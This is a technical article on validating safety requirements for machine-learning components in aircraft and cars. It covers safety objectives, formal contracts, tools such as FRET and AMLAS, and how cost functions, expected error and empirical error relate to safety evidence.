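# Validating requirements for machine-learning components: cost functions, expected error and empirical error as safety evidence

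## What is being validated, and when

Requirement validation is the step in systems engineering where engineers check that a product meeting a requirement will also meet the need behind it. When the product contains a machine-learning component, the requirement usually sets a numerical limit on how often the component may give a wrong answer and states which wrong answers matter. For example, an aircraft maker might require that a camera system miss no more than a given share of warning signs. Someone then has to show that this share is small enough for the aircraft to be safe, preferably before anyone spends money on training the model. Much of the difficulty lies in connecting the limit, which comes from safety engineering, with what statistics can prove from data about the model's errors.

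### Hazards and safety objectives

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, such as an aircraft, a car's brakes, a reactor shutdown system or a hospital ventilator. No such system is free of risk. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies committee report, treats risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe once its risk falls below what society tolerates. That risk can be very low. At the 2022 accident rate for airliners, a person taking one jet flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

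A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives the example of a car following another too closely. Aviation engineers call their hazards failure conditions, which include both the loss of a function and its malfunction.

A safety objective sets an upper limit on the probability of a hazardous event per flight, per hour or per demand (each occasion on which the system has to act). The limit is lower for events with worse consequences. On large passenger aircraft, the limit per flight hour is 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one, 10⁻⁵ for a major one, and 10⁻³ for a minor one, which slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work.

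Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains where the one-in-a-billion figure comes from. The calculation assumes 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which makes about 10⁷ flight hours. It also assumes that each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece. If none of those 100 conditions should occur in the life of the whole fleet, the probability of each must be no more than roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour. Modern fleets are far larger, so the calculation no longer supports the figure, and regulators treat it as an aid to judgement. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance on severity and probability, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), offers one acceptable way of complying with the regulation and does not have the force of law.

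*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a system that helps taxiing aircraft keep out of areas marked with No Entry signs. A neural network detects the signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system alerts the crew when the aircraft gets close to one. The hazards are a malfunctioning alert and the loss of the alert without the crew knowing. Both rank as minor, with a safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour, largely because the pilots are also looking out for the signs, so the same network would need a stricter limit if there were no pilots.

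### From concept to finished system

Development passes through much the same phases in aviation, cars and railways. In the concept phase engineers decide what the system should do and under what conditions, list its hazards and judge how severe each would be. In the architecture phase they divide the system into components and write requirements for each, including its share of the permitted risk. Implementation follows, in which people write code, build hardware and train models. After that come tests of single components, then of components working together, then of the whole system in conditions like those of real use. Engineers draw the sequence as a V, going down the left side from system to component and up the right side from component to system. (European aviation guidance widens the V into a W for learned components.)

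*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from firms including Airbus, Renault and Thales, lists the usual steps for airborne equipment, with requirements validation before implementation and verification after it. Much of the validation can be done on paper, before the equipment exists. For instance, engineers can use a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that would cause a hazard, alone or in combination. They assume that every component fails exactly as often as its requirement permits, combine the probabilities through the tree, and compare the result with the safety objective. If the hazard is too likely, at least one of the requirements is wrong, no matter how well a component is later built to meet it.

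The usual reason for validating requirements early is that errors found late cost far more to fix. Rushby concludes from aviation incident reports that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming mistakes. The sample is narrow, because manufacturers do not publish their internal data and outsiders see only the failures that led to an investigation. Still, it suggests that the weak step is the one from system requirements to software requirements.

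A further reason applies to learned components, where the requirement determines how much data to collect. The National Academies describe designers training on trial data, plotting accuracy against the amount of data, and reading off how much data a given accuracy target would require. This is sensible planning, but it can tempt a team to set the target by how much data it can afford. Whether that target is safe depends on the hazard, which the plot does not show.

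### How a supervised model learns

Delseny and colleagues consider only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, as a reasonable first step towards certification. Most of the work on error requirements has the same scope.

Supervised learning uses pairs of an input x, such as a camera image, and a label y, the correct answer for that input, such as "No Entry sign present". The model is a function f that returns a prediction f(x). It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large neural network has millions or billions of them. A training algorithm computes a cost for the discrepancy between f(x) and y on the training examples, changes the parameters a little so that the average cost falls, and repeats. The model therefore learns to recognise a sign from examples, without anyone writing down how to do it. The aim is for the model to generalise, which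 means giving correct answers on inputs that were not among the examples.

Developers divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters. They use the validation set to compare trained versions of the model and settle choices that training leaves open, such as the number of layers in the network. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to estimate how the finished model will perform on new inputs. The sets are separate because every choice based on a data set fits the model to that set a little more, which makes its score on that set too optimistic.

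The system installed in an aircraft or car includes more than the model. In the braking example, software converts the video signal into images of the kind the network was trained on, and other software then confirms a sign only if the network detects one in enough images from a short sequence. The network is the learned model, and together with this software and its hardware it forms the learned component. Safety engineers set requirements for the component as a whole, and a model error on one image does not necessarily cause a component error.

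### Three meanings of "validation"

*V&V methods for SCP evaluation of automated systems* (de la Vara and Schlick, 2020) catalogues 53 methods of verification and validation for safety, cybersecurity and privacy, and was produced for the European research project VALU3S. It takes its definitions of verification and validation from an international vocabulary standard. Verification confirms that a product fulfils its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use.

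Validation in that sense is system validation, which can only be done once a system exists. For the sign detector, it would mean taxiing the equipped aircraft around airports to find out whether the alerts keep it out of prohibited areas. Requirement validation also assesses fitness for purpose, but of a requirement rather than a system. For the detector, engineers would ask whether a component that missed no more than the specified share of signs would keep the hazard within its safety objective. They can answer that before any component exists. The vocabulary standard also covers this kind of validation, since its definition of V&V as a whole includes determining whether requirements are complete and correct.

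The term "validation set" comes from data science, where validation has a different meaning. Developers use the validation set while building the model, and a good score on it shows at most that one version of the model did better than another, not that the score is high enough for any particular use. A note in the catalogue describes the data scientist's term as "distinct to the term used in the context of V&V". The note is needed because the same entry is titled "Machine learning model validation" and describes the test set, too, as data that developers use to validate the model. If a supplier reports that a detector "passed validation at 98 percent", a safety engineer learns very little until the supplier explains which activity that was.

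### Why learned components are a special case

Conventional standards regulate how carefully people develop software, without assigning a probability to its failure. The main aviation software standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) explains that the level determines how much rigour the developer must show. Under the preceding edition, DO-178B, developers had to meet 66 objectives at level A and 28 at level D, such as those for reviews, tests and tracing code back to requirements. Pai notes that the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software; only hardware receives a numerical safety objective.

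Car makers work in a similar way under ISO 26262, whose levels run from A, the lowest risk, to D, the highest. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software methods in the standard, recommended more or less strongly depending on the level. The standard covers both random hardware faults and systematic ones, which result from mistakes in design or manufacture. It covers only systematic faults in software, because ordinary code does not wear out and fails only when somebody has made a mistake that more care might have caught.

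Rushby finds a puzzle here. Safety objectives are rates, while the evidence for software is all about correctness, so why should more evidence of correctness justify a lower rate of failure? The proposed answer runs through the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it operates:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect)

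Aircraft certification in effect sets the last factor to 1 and relies on rigorous development to make the first one tiny. Rushby doubts that the first factor gets as small as 10⁻⁹, given the incidents on record, but the reasoning at least connects rigorous development with safety.

A learned model breaks that connection in two places, the first of which is the specification. Reviewing code or tracing it to requirements presupposes a written account of correct behaviour, and nobody has a complete one for "recognise a pedestrian". The National Academies describe the training examples as the specification of a learned component, but add that it will always be incomplete. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases and a training set covers only its own. Weighting methods by how strongly ISO 26262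 recommends them, they estimate that about half of the standard's verification and testing methods remain usable without a specification. With a specification but a model whose workings people cannot interpret, they estimate that 26 percent of the verification methods and 97 percent of the testing methods remain. A neural network for pedestrian detection lacks a complete specification and is hard to interpret, so at best about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would be left.

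The other difference is that engineers expect the model to be wrong sometimes. Its training examples are only a sample, the family of functions it belongs to may not contain the right one, and the training algorithm may not find the best function in that family. The probability of imperfection in Rushby's inequality is therefore 1 or close to it, so the bound on failure depends almost entirely on the other factor, which is an error rate. Nuclear regulators already assume that protection software is imperfect and require extensive random testing, typically to show fewer than one failure in a thousand demands.

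The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 percent, excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ expected of critical subsystems, and judge the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is rough, because one figure counts mistakes per image and the other counts failures of a subsystem, and an architecture can stop many mistakes from becoming failures. But it does rule out relying on a single network alone for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three cases. Where a model's error level is far above the acceptable risk, extra rigour in developing it is irrelevant, and something independent of the model has to filter its errors. Where the two are comparable, model errors and development mistakes both matter. Existing standards are enough only where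 the model's errors are negligible compared with ordinary engineering faults.

Researchers disagree about how far the old standards can cover machine learning. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of avionics practice, argues that design from data jeopardises some fundamentals of the usual safety argument. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* argues that a learned component can still satisfy DO-178C at level D, the level for minor failure conditions such as those of the sign detector. For more critical functions, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) proposes giving the learned function both a development level and a required failure probability, so developers would have to follow the process for that level and also compute the failure probability.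 Pai expects aviation rules to require both. Car makers have partly moved in this direction with a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. An early version included a method for estimating how many kilometres of driving data an emergency braking system needs, based on how often rear-end collisions happen without one.

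### From safety objective to argument

When an error rate is part of the evidence, a chain of reasoning has to connect it to the hazard. The chain starts with the safety objective, which for the sign detector is at most 10⁻³ lost alerts per flight hour. Engineers derive from this objective a requirement on the learned component, perhaps a limit on the share of signs it may miss within its operating domain, the described range of conditions in which it has to work. A cost function then defines what counts as a miss by assigning a number to every pair of prediction and correct answer, say 1 for a missed sign and 0 for a detected one.

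The expected error is the average of that cost over real use, with each kind of input weighted by how often it occurs. The requirement limits this average. A fixed model always gives the same answer to the same input, so the randomness comes from which inputs arrive. Nobody can measure the expected error directly, because most of the inputs have not arrived yet. Developers can measure the empirical error, which is the same average over a finite data set, but it may differ from the expected error by chance or because the data do not resemble operation. Finally, engineers set out the argument in an assurance case, explaining why the measured figure supports a claim about the expected error, why that claim satisfies the requirement, and why the requirement protects the safety objective.

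Requirement validation covers the upper part of this chain, which engineers can write down and check during the concept and architecture phases. Verification covers the lower part and can only begin once a model has been trained. If the aircraft needs a detector that misses at most one sign in a thousand but the requirement permits one in a hundred, a detector that misses one in two hundred will pass verification even though it misses too many signs for the aircraft.

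## Stating a requirement formally and checking it before a model exists

Nobody can check whether a learned component meets a draft requirement such as "The car shall detect pedestrians reliably", because it leaves open who counts as a pedestrian, how far away the car must detect them and how often it may fail. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, takes a similar phrase and lists what engineers would have to add: the characteristics that define a pedestrian, the distance at which detection must work, how much of the person other objects may hide, and how many consecutive errors the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, would add lighting, clothing, posture and the density of foot traffic, and would vary the required detection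 range by driving situation.

Burton states a requirement as a contract with two parts. The assumptions describe the inputs the component must handle, and the guarantee describes the outputs it must produce for those inputs. For a learned component, the contract must also include the probability with which the guarantee must hold and the confidence with which developers must show that it does.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, work through a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. AMLAS is a process from the University of York for building a safety argument around a learned component. Rearranged as a contract, one of its example requirements reads roughly like this:

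- Assumptions: the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the light is within a defined range, and the camera is working.
- Guarantee: the component reports correctly whether anyone is on or close to the crossing, whatever their pose.
- Probability: at least 0.93.
- Confidence: 95 percent.

The working camera and the confidence level are additions to the AMLAS example. The confidence level limits how often developers accept a bad component because it passed a finite test by luck. For example, a component that is right on only 90 percent of images might still get 95 right in a test of 100.

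### Burton's formalisation

In its strict form the contract is

∀ i ∈ I. A(i) ⇒ G(i, M_S(i))

Here, I is the set of all possible inputs and i is one of them. A(i) is true if i meets the assumptions. M_S is the learned component (Burton writes M_M for the model alone), so M_S(i) is its output for input i. G(i, M_S(i)) is true if that output is acceptable for that input. The formula means that for every input, if the assumptions hold, so does the guarantee. An input that breaks the assumptions satisfies the formula whatever the component does, so a team could meet the contract by choosing assumptions that exclude every difficult case. Someone therefore has to show that the assumptions hold in service, which Burton mentions but does not pursue.

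No trained model for a realistic task will meet the guarantee on every input. Burton therefore relaxes the contract to a probability:

[Σ P_ODD(i) over all i with A(i) and G(i, M_S(i))] / [Σ P_ODD(i) over all i with A(i)] ≥ AC

P_ODD(i) is the probability that input i occurs in the operating domain, and these probabilities sum to 1 over all inputs. The denominator sums the probabilities of the inputs that meet the assumptions, and the numerator sums only those for which the component also meets its guarantee. The quotient is the probability that the guarantee holds, given that the assumptions do. AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest value of this quotient that engineers will accept. If the cost function assigns 1 to a broken guarantee and 0 to a kept one, the expected error over the inputs that meet the assumptions is 1 minus the quotient.

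Because nobody can know P_ODD perfectly for something as complex as automated driving, Burton substitutes a measured failure rate, which is the empirical error for the same cost:

λ = (number of measured inputs with A(i) but not G(i, M_S(i))) / (number of measured inputs with A(i)), with 1 − λ > AC

Counting failures gives every input the same weight. Suppose a component fails on 0.1 percent of daytime images and 2 percent of night images, and a tenth of the driving happens at night. Its failure rate in service is 0.29 percent, but a test set with equal numbers of day and night images would show 1.05 percent. The formulas also contain no confidence level, and because they average over all inputs, they don't show how failures cluster. Burton therefore allows other kinds of guarantees, such as a maximum number of successive errors.

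### Five checks on paper

Once a requirement has this form, engineers can examine it before anyone trains a model. They can check for:

- sufficiency: a component that meets the requirement secures the system requirement above it;
- consistency: no two requirements conflict;
- realizability: some component could satisfy the requirements for every allowed input;
- attainability: the sensors and the data carry enough information for a model to succeed;
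- testability: a feasible test could confirm that the component meets the requirement.

A little arithmetic can expose a good deal. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains a pedestrian, and the requirements ask for a recall and a precision of at least 0.95 each. Recall is the share of pedestrian images in which the component detects the pedestrian, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. A million images include 1,000 with a pedestrian, of which the component must detect at least 950. If it detects exactly 950, a precision of 0.95 allows 1,000 detections in all, so 50 may be false. Those 50 have to come from 999,000 images with nobody in them, which makes a false-positive rate of about 5 in 100,000. Perfect recall would raise the allowance only to 52 false detections. For prevalence π, recall r and required precision p, the rule is

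false-positive rate ≤ π r (1 − p) / (p (1 − π))

The false-positive limit of 5 in 100,000 is unstated, so a team could easily overlook it. A detector with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent has a precision of 0.99 on a test set where half the images contain pedestrians. In service, where one image in 1,000 contains a pedestrian, it would produce 9,990 false detections for every 950 correct ones, a precision below 0.09. The prevalence therefore belongs among the contract's assumptions. A detector that just meets the limit gives an average of one false detection in 20,000 empty images, so a test set of a few thousand images could hardly distinguish it from one with a false-positive rate several times higher.

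### Sufficiency

Requirements engineers have a compact way of writing the sufficiency check, which Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply to machine learning:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification of the machine and R for what people need from it. The symbol ⊨ means that whenever D and S are true, R must be true. For example, R might be that the car does not hit pedestrians, S that it detects every visible pedestrian and brakes, and D that pedestrians are visible. In thick fog D is false, and the car can hit someone while working as specified.

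Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found in *The missing link* that safety cases for automated driving lacked this step. Engineers stated safety requirements for the whole vehicle and argued about the performance of the perception component, but gave no argument connecting the two. They propose a template for that argument. Where the connection is numerical, a fault tree can provide it, as in Pai's work on the airport sign detector.

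AMLAS names two common ways of validating requirements. Domain experts can review the documents, or engineers can simulate a system that meets the requirements and watch what happens in a range of scenarios. The simulation does not need a trained model, because engineers can add errors to the true positions of the simulated pedestrians at exactly the rate the requirement permits.

The result depends heavily on the pattern of errors they choose. Suppose the detector has the 0.93 accuracy from the crossing example, and all its errors are misses on images that contain someone. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of ten misses in a row is about 3 in a trillion, and the misses will hardly affect braking. If the detector instead misses certain people in every image, the braking system never receives a detection for 7 percent of pedestrians. Both detectors meet the requirement,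 so it is not sufficient without a limit on consecutive misses.

Under AMLAS, developers record the results of this validation and cite them in the safety case as evidence that the requirements are valid. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) does this for an emergency braking system. Its learned component must recognise pedestrians satisfactorily and reject inputs unlike its training data, so that the car does not brake unnecessarily. The evidence is a Fagan inspection, a structured group review of the documents. Reviewers may well notice that a limit on consecutive misses is absent, but they cannot tell by reading how many collisions a given miss rate would cause. AMLAS offers little help with this. The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) finds that AMLAS explains what developers need to demonstrate but gives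 them neither a detailed method for writing the requirements nor criteria for judging them.

### Consistency and realizability

Requirements can be consistent and still be impossible to meet. Suppose a component must raise an alert one second before any pedestrian steps off the kerb. It could do so for any single crossing, but no component can do so for every pedestrian, because some will not yet have decided to cross. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, define a realizability check as determining whether an implementation exists that always complies, whatever its environment does.

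NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, automates the check. Users write each requirement in restricted English with fixed slots for when it applies, which component it concerns, how the component must respond and how quickly. The tool translates the sentence into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what is true at which times, and can then search for conflicts. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) adds a slot for probability to the restricted English.

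Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used FRET to formalise requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. They started with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis and ended with 117 distinct ones after splitting some and merging others that specified the same behaviour. FRET requires precise terms, so detecting collisions "with a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9, and acting "in a timely manner" became acting within 30 seconds. Both numbers came from an expert's experience with laboratory dressing experiments. FRET cannot determine whether missing up to one potential collision in ten is acceptable, because that depends on the injuries that could result. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a well-formed requirement is not necessarily correct.

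The realizability check found mistakes in the requirements. One requirement made the robot confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk, which conflicted with two others that made it use several modes of communication first. Many groups of requirements were also impossible to satisfy at the first moment because nobody had specified the robot's initial state. Some checks ran out of time. The paper does not report whether the proposed repair removed the conflict.

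The tool has a more serious limitation for learned components, because it drops the probabilities before checking realizability. A requirement to detect collisions with a probability of at least 0.9 becomes a requirement to detect all of them. The check may therefore find a conflict that the permitted errors would have resolved, and it cannot find conflicts between numerical limits. In the pedestrian example, it would miss the conflict between a cap of 900 detections per million images and the required recall, which needs at least 950. Engineers still have to check the error rates by hand, although NASA presents conflict detection as a help towards complete and correct requirements.

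### Attainability and testability

Simple geometry can show whether some requirements are attainable. One example in AMLAS requires the box a detector draws around a pedestrian to be at most 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1 metre tall and 30 centimetres wide, standing 50 metres away, is about 20 pixels tall and 6 pixels wide, so the box may be only 0.6 of a pixel too wide. People labelling the training images could not reliably draw boxes that exact. Even with a better network, the team would need a longer lens, a shorter distance or a looser requirement.

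Other limits show up only in trials. Bennaceur and colleagues treat each failure as evidence of an obstacle, their term for a condition that prevents the system from reaching a goal. They tested automatic braking in a driving simulator, using a standard object detector trained on general images. The detector consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger braking, and also missed them in moderate fog. They identified two obstacles from these failures, small apparent size and poor visibility, and then considered whether to change the data, the model, the rest of the system or the requirement.

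Training the detector further on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians cut the collision rate in the failing clear-weather scenarios from 100 percent to zero. This suggests that the camera images contained enough information and the training data was at fault. Changing the braking rule so that the car began to brake at 30 percent confidence and braked fully above 85 percent also helped, reducing collisions with children from every run to 2 in 25. These results come from small numbers of simulator runs (the fog experiment had five per type of pedestrian), and Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that their search finds every failure or that the cycle of repairs ever ends. The method needs a working detector, but a team can borrow one and use the method well before training its own.

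A testable requirement needs a numerical target and reliable labels to test against. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, say performance requirements should be quantitative, with tolerances where they apply. Burton points out that the lower the permitted failure rate, the more precisely the failure rate must be estimated. Labels can be unreliable even when the same person provides them. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 percent of the time. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, but a test can't confirm an error rate of 1 percent if more than 1 percent of its labels are wrong.

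### A requirement traced from top to bottom

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, traced one safety requirement down to a model. The system keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway, and a neural network finds the lane markings in camera images. Their template for requirements on the learned component extends FRET's with slots for a metric, a threshold, the number of inputs to evaluate, a probability of failure and a confidence level. They leave the confidence level for later work.

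| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The car leaves the safe drivable area with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The estimated sideways position is wrong by more than 0.66 m for no more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Model | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |
| Model | Average mean squared error of detected lane markings below 0.66 m |

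The step from 143 frames to a required accuracy is the hardest to follow. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist, and they want the probability of failure over the whole run to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Their figures fit a calculation in which each failed frame makes the next failure 1.05 times as likely, and the 143 probabilities are multiplied together. The initial failure rate can then be at most 0.027, so the accuracy must be at least 0.973. However, they set the requirement at 0.889, which permits four times as many errors. They justify this figure by other safeguards in the architecture and by offline validation results, but readers cannot reproduce the step because the full derivations are deferred to later work.

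The growth model gives an impossible failure probability, above 1, from about the 75th frame on. Capping it at 1 would raise the permissible starting failure rate from 0.027 to about 0.24, and an accuracy requirement of 0.889 would then be stricter than necessary. The answer therefore depends largely on the factor of 1.05 and on how the model treats long runs, and the paper gives no measurements to support either.

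The recall figure has a similar problem. If lane markings are present in 90 percent of frames, a detector with a recall of 0.91 can miss them in about 8 percent of all frames. That is consistent with an accuracy of 0.889 but is three times the error rate of 0.027. The limit on position error fails the sufficiency check, which simple arithmetic can show before any images are collected. Mean squared error is measured in square metres, so a detector that was off by 0.8 metres in every frame would have a mean squared error of 0.64. It would meet the limit but always break the 0.66-metre requirement.

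Shahbeigi and colleagues also describe problems that better calculation would not solve. Failing to detect a pedestrian can be fatal if the pedestrian is in the car's path but harmless if they are on the pavement. An average failure rate also cannot account for a failure that a particular input triggers every time, so they require developers to eliminate such failures and repeat the safety process. Because conditions vary, they divide the operating domain into parts, such as sun and rain, and set requirements for each until the whole domain is covered. The survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins adds that retraining can break the link between a requirement and the model's behaviour. It found few concrete solutions and recommends satisfaction arguments, which are written explanations of why meeting the lower-level requirements satisfies the higher-level one.

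### Can anyone specify "pedestrian"?

All of this assumes that someone can say when the guarantee holds. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) objects that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable", because categories such as "pedestrian" are human ones without exact boundaries. Salay and Czarnecki illustrate the difficulty with a rule in formal logic that an image shows a pedestrian if it contains two different legs, a torso, two arms and a head, suitably connected. Applying the rule to pixels requires definitions of a leg and a torso, which are as hard to give as the definition of a pedestrian.

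One reply is to specify only part of the concept. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests that if a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, software can discard any detection taller than that. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger trial with 243 logical rules for labelling driving videos, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Whatever the confidence threshold, at least 89 percent of the predictions from six advanced models broke at least one rule. Some of the labels in the training data broke rules too. People can evidently write partial specifications that machines can check. But a model could satisfy all 243 rules and still fail to detect a child, and how much partial specification is enough is an open problem, according to Shahbeigi and Hawkins.

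The other reply is to base the requirement on human vision. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) require that a change to an image that does not affect people's judgement not affect the model's. They altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur and noise, and measured the visible damage on a scale from 0 to 1. About 2,000 participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". For each alteration, Hu and colleagues found the level of damage at which human accuracy dropped significantly: 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for colour jitter. Up to that level, a model's accuracy on the altered images must be no lower than on the originals. A second requirement, that the model's answers stay the same, can be checked without correct labels.

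This is also relevant to whether the requirement can be met, since an image that people can still recognise must contain enough information for recognition. But the thresholds are valid only for one task and one kind of image. With a set of low-resolution pictures, the threshold for frost fell to 0.61.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. Some of the failures were large, with accuracy falling by as much as 8 percentage points. Others were due more to the test than to the model. ResNet50, for example, scored 99.53 percent on clean images and 99.08 percent on noisy ones. Given the spread in the estimates, to pass it would have needed to score about one point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones, which would put its score above 100 percent. As applied there, the requirement fails the testability check, and a larger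 sample would be needed to narrow the spread.

The human baseline also sets a limit only on how much a model's performance may deteriorate. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model that classifies one image in three correctly both before and after a change in brightness satisfies the accuracy requirement. The acceptable number of errors still has to be derived from the hazard.

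## Cost functions: what counts as an error and how much it matters

Engineers use the term "cost function" for both the training cost, which the training algorithm reduces, and the evaluation cost, which the requirement limits. These costs can rank the same two models differently, and neither is the same as the actual harm to people and property. For example, developers of the airport sign detector might train it with a cost that depends on the network's confidence in each image, then evaluate it with a cost of 1 for every missed sign. A missed sign might put an aircraft in a closed area, or cause no harm if the pilots saw the sign themselves.

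*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes the usual cost function as an abstract measure of the distance between a prediction and the true value. The function is relevant to safety only once someone links its values to harm to people.

### The common cost functions

Suppose a model estimates the probability q that an image contains a pedestrian. The label y is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.

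- The zero-one cost is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. The model needs a threshold to turn q into an answer, such as reporting a pedestrian when q is above 0.5.
- Squared error is (q − y)². Developers use it more often for quantities such as distance or angle.
- Cross-entropy is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
- A cost matrix is a table with a row for each possible prediction and a column for each true answer. Each entry is the cost of that combination.

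For an image that does contain a pedestrian, the first three costs come out as follows:

| Model's probability q | Zero-one | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 | 4.61 |

### Why developers train on a stand-in

The zero-one cost gives a training algorithm no direction in which to change the parameters, because a small change usually leaves every answer the same. In the table, raising q from 0.01 to 0.4 leaves the zero-one cost unchanged but cuts the cross-entropy by 80 percent. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, add that minimising the zero-one cost directly is computationally intractable for many families of models. Developers therefore minimise a substitute cost, called a surrogate, and hope that the error rate falls with it.

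Bartlett and colleagues worked out when minimising a stand-in cost also minimises the error rate. They label the two classes +1 and −1 and let the model produce a score f(x), whose sign is its prediction. The margin m = y f(x), where y is the true label, is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one, and the stand-in cost is some function φ(m). They call φ classification-calibrated if, for every input where one class is more likely than the other, putting the score on the wrong side of zero raises the lowest average cost the model could achieve. A convex φ, one whose graph never bends downwards, is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at m = 0 and its slope there is negative. Cross-entropy meets this condition because, in terms of the margin, it is ln(1 + e^−m), which has a slope of −1/2 at zero.

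A cost function can look reasonable and still fail to separate the more likely class from the less likely one. For example, a cost of e^−2m for negative margins and e^−m for positive ones is convex and always decreasing, but has a kink at zero. Because of the kink, the score that minimizes the expected cost is exactly 0 for any input whose probability of being in the positive class is between one third and two thirds. A perfectly trained model would therefore give the same score to an image that is 40 percent likely to contain a pedestrian and one that is 60 percent likely to.

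For calibrated costs, they also prove how closely the error rate follows the stand-in:

ψ(R − R*) ≤ R_φ − R_φ*

R is the model's error rate and R* is the lowest error rate that any function could achieve. R_φ and R_φ* are the model's expected stand-in cost and the lowest that any function could achieve, and ψ depends on φ. For the hinge cost, max(0, 1 − m), ψ(θ) is θ, so a model within 0.01 of the lowest possible hinge cost has an error rate within 1 percentage point of the best. For cross-entropy, ψ(θ) is roughly θ²/2, so being within 0.01 of the minimum guarantees only that the error rate is within about 14 points of the best. Developers therefore still have to count errors, because a training cost close to its minimum is weak evidence about them.

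The theorem also compares the model with every possible function and uses averages over the true distribution, so it doesn't account for the limits of a particular network, an optimiser that stops early, or finite data. Even R* may be too high. For example, if darkness completely hides 2 percent of pedestrians from the camera, no training cost will enable the model to detect them.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

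The zero-one cost treats a missed pedestrian and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose 10 percent of images contain a pedestrian, and a team has to choose between two detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian images missed | 1% | 5% |
| False alarms on empty images | 10% | 1% |
| Average cost if a miss costs 1 | 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.091 | 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.014 |
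| Average cost if a miss costs 100 | 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 | 0.5 + 0.009 ≈ 0.51 |

A false alarm costs 1 throughout. On plain error, B is much better than A, which is only slightly better than a detector that never reports anyone and would score 0.10. If a miss costs 100, A is better. The two are equal when a miss costs 20.25, so to choose A the team only has to agree that a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, not on an exact figure.

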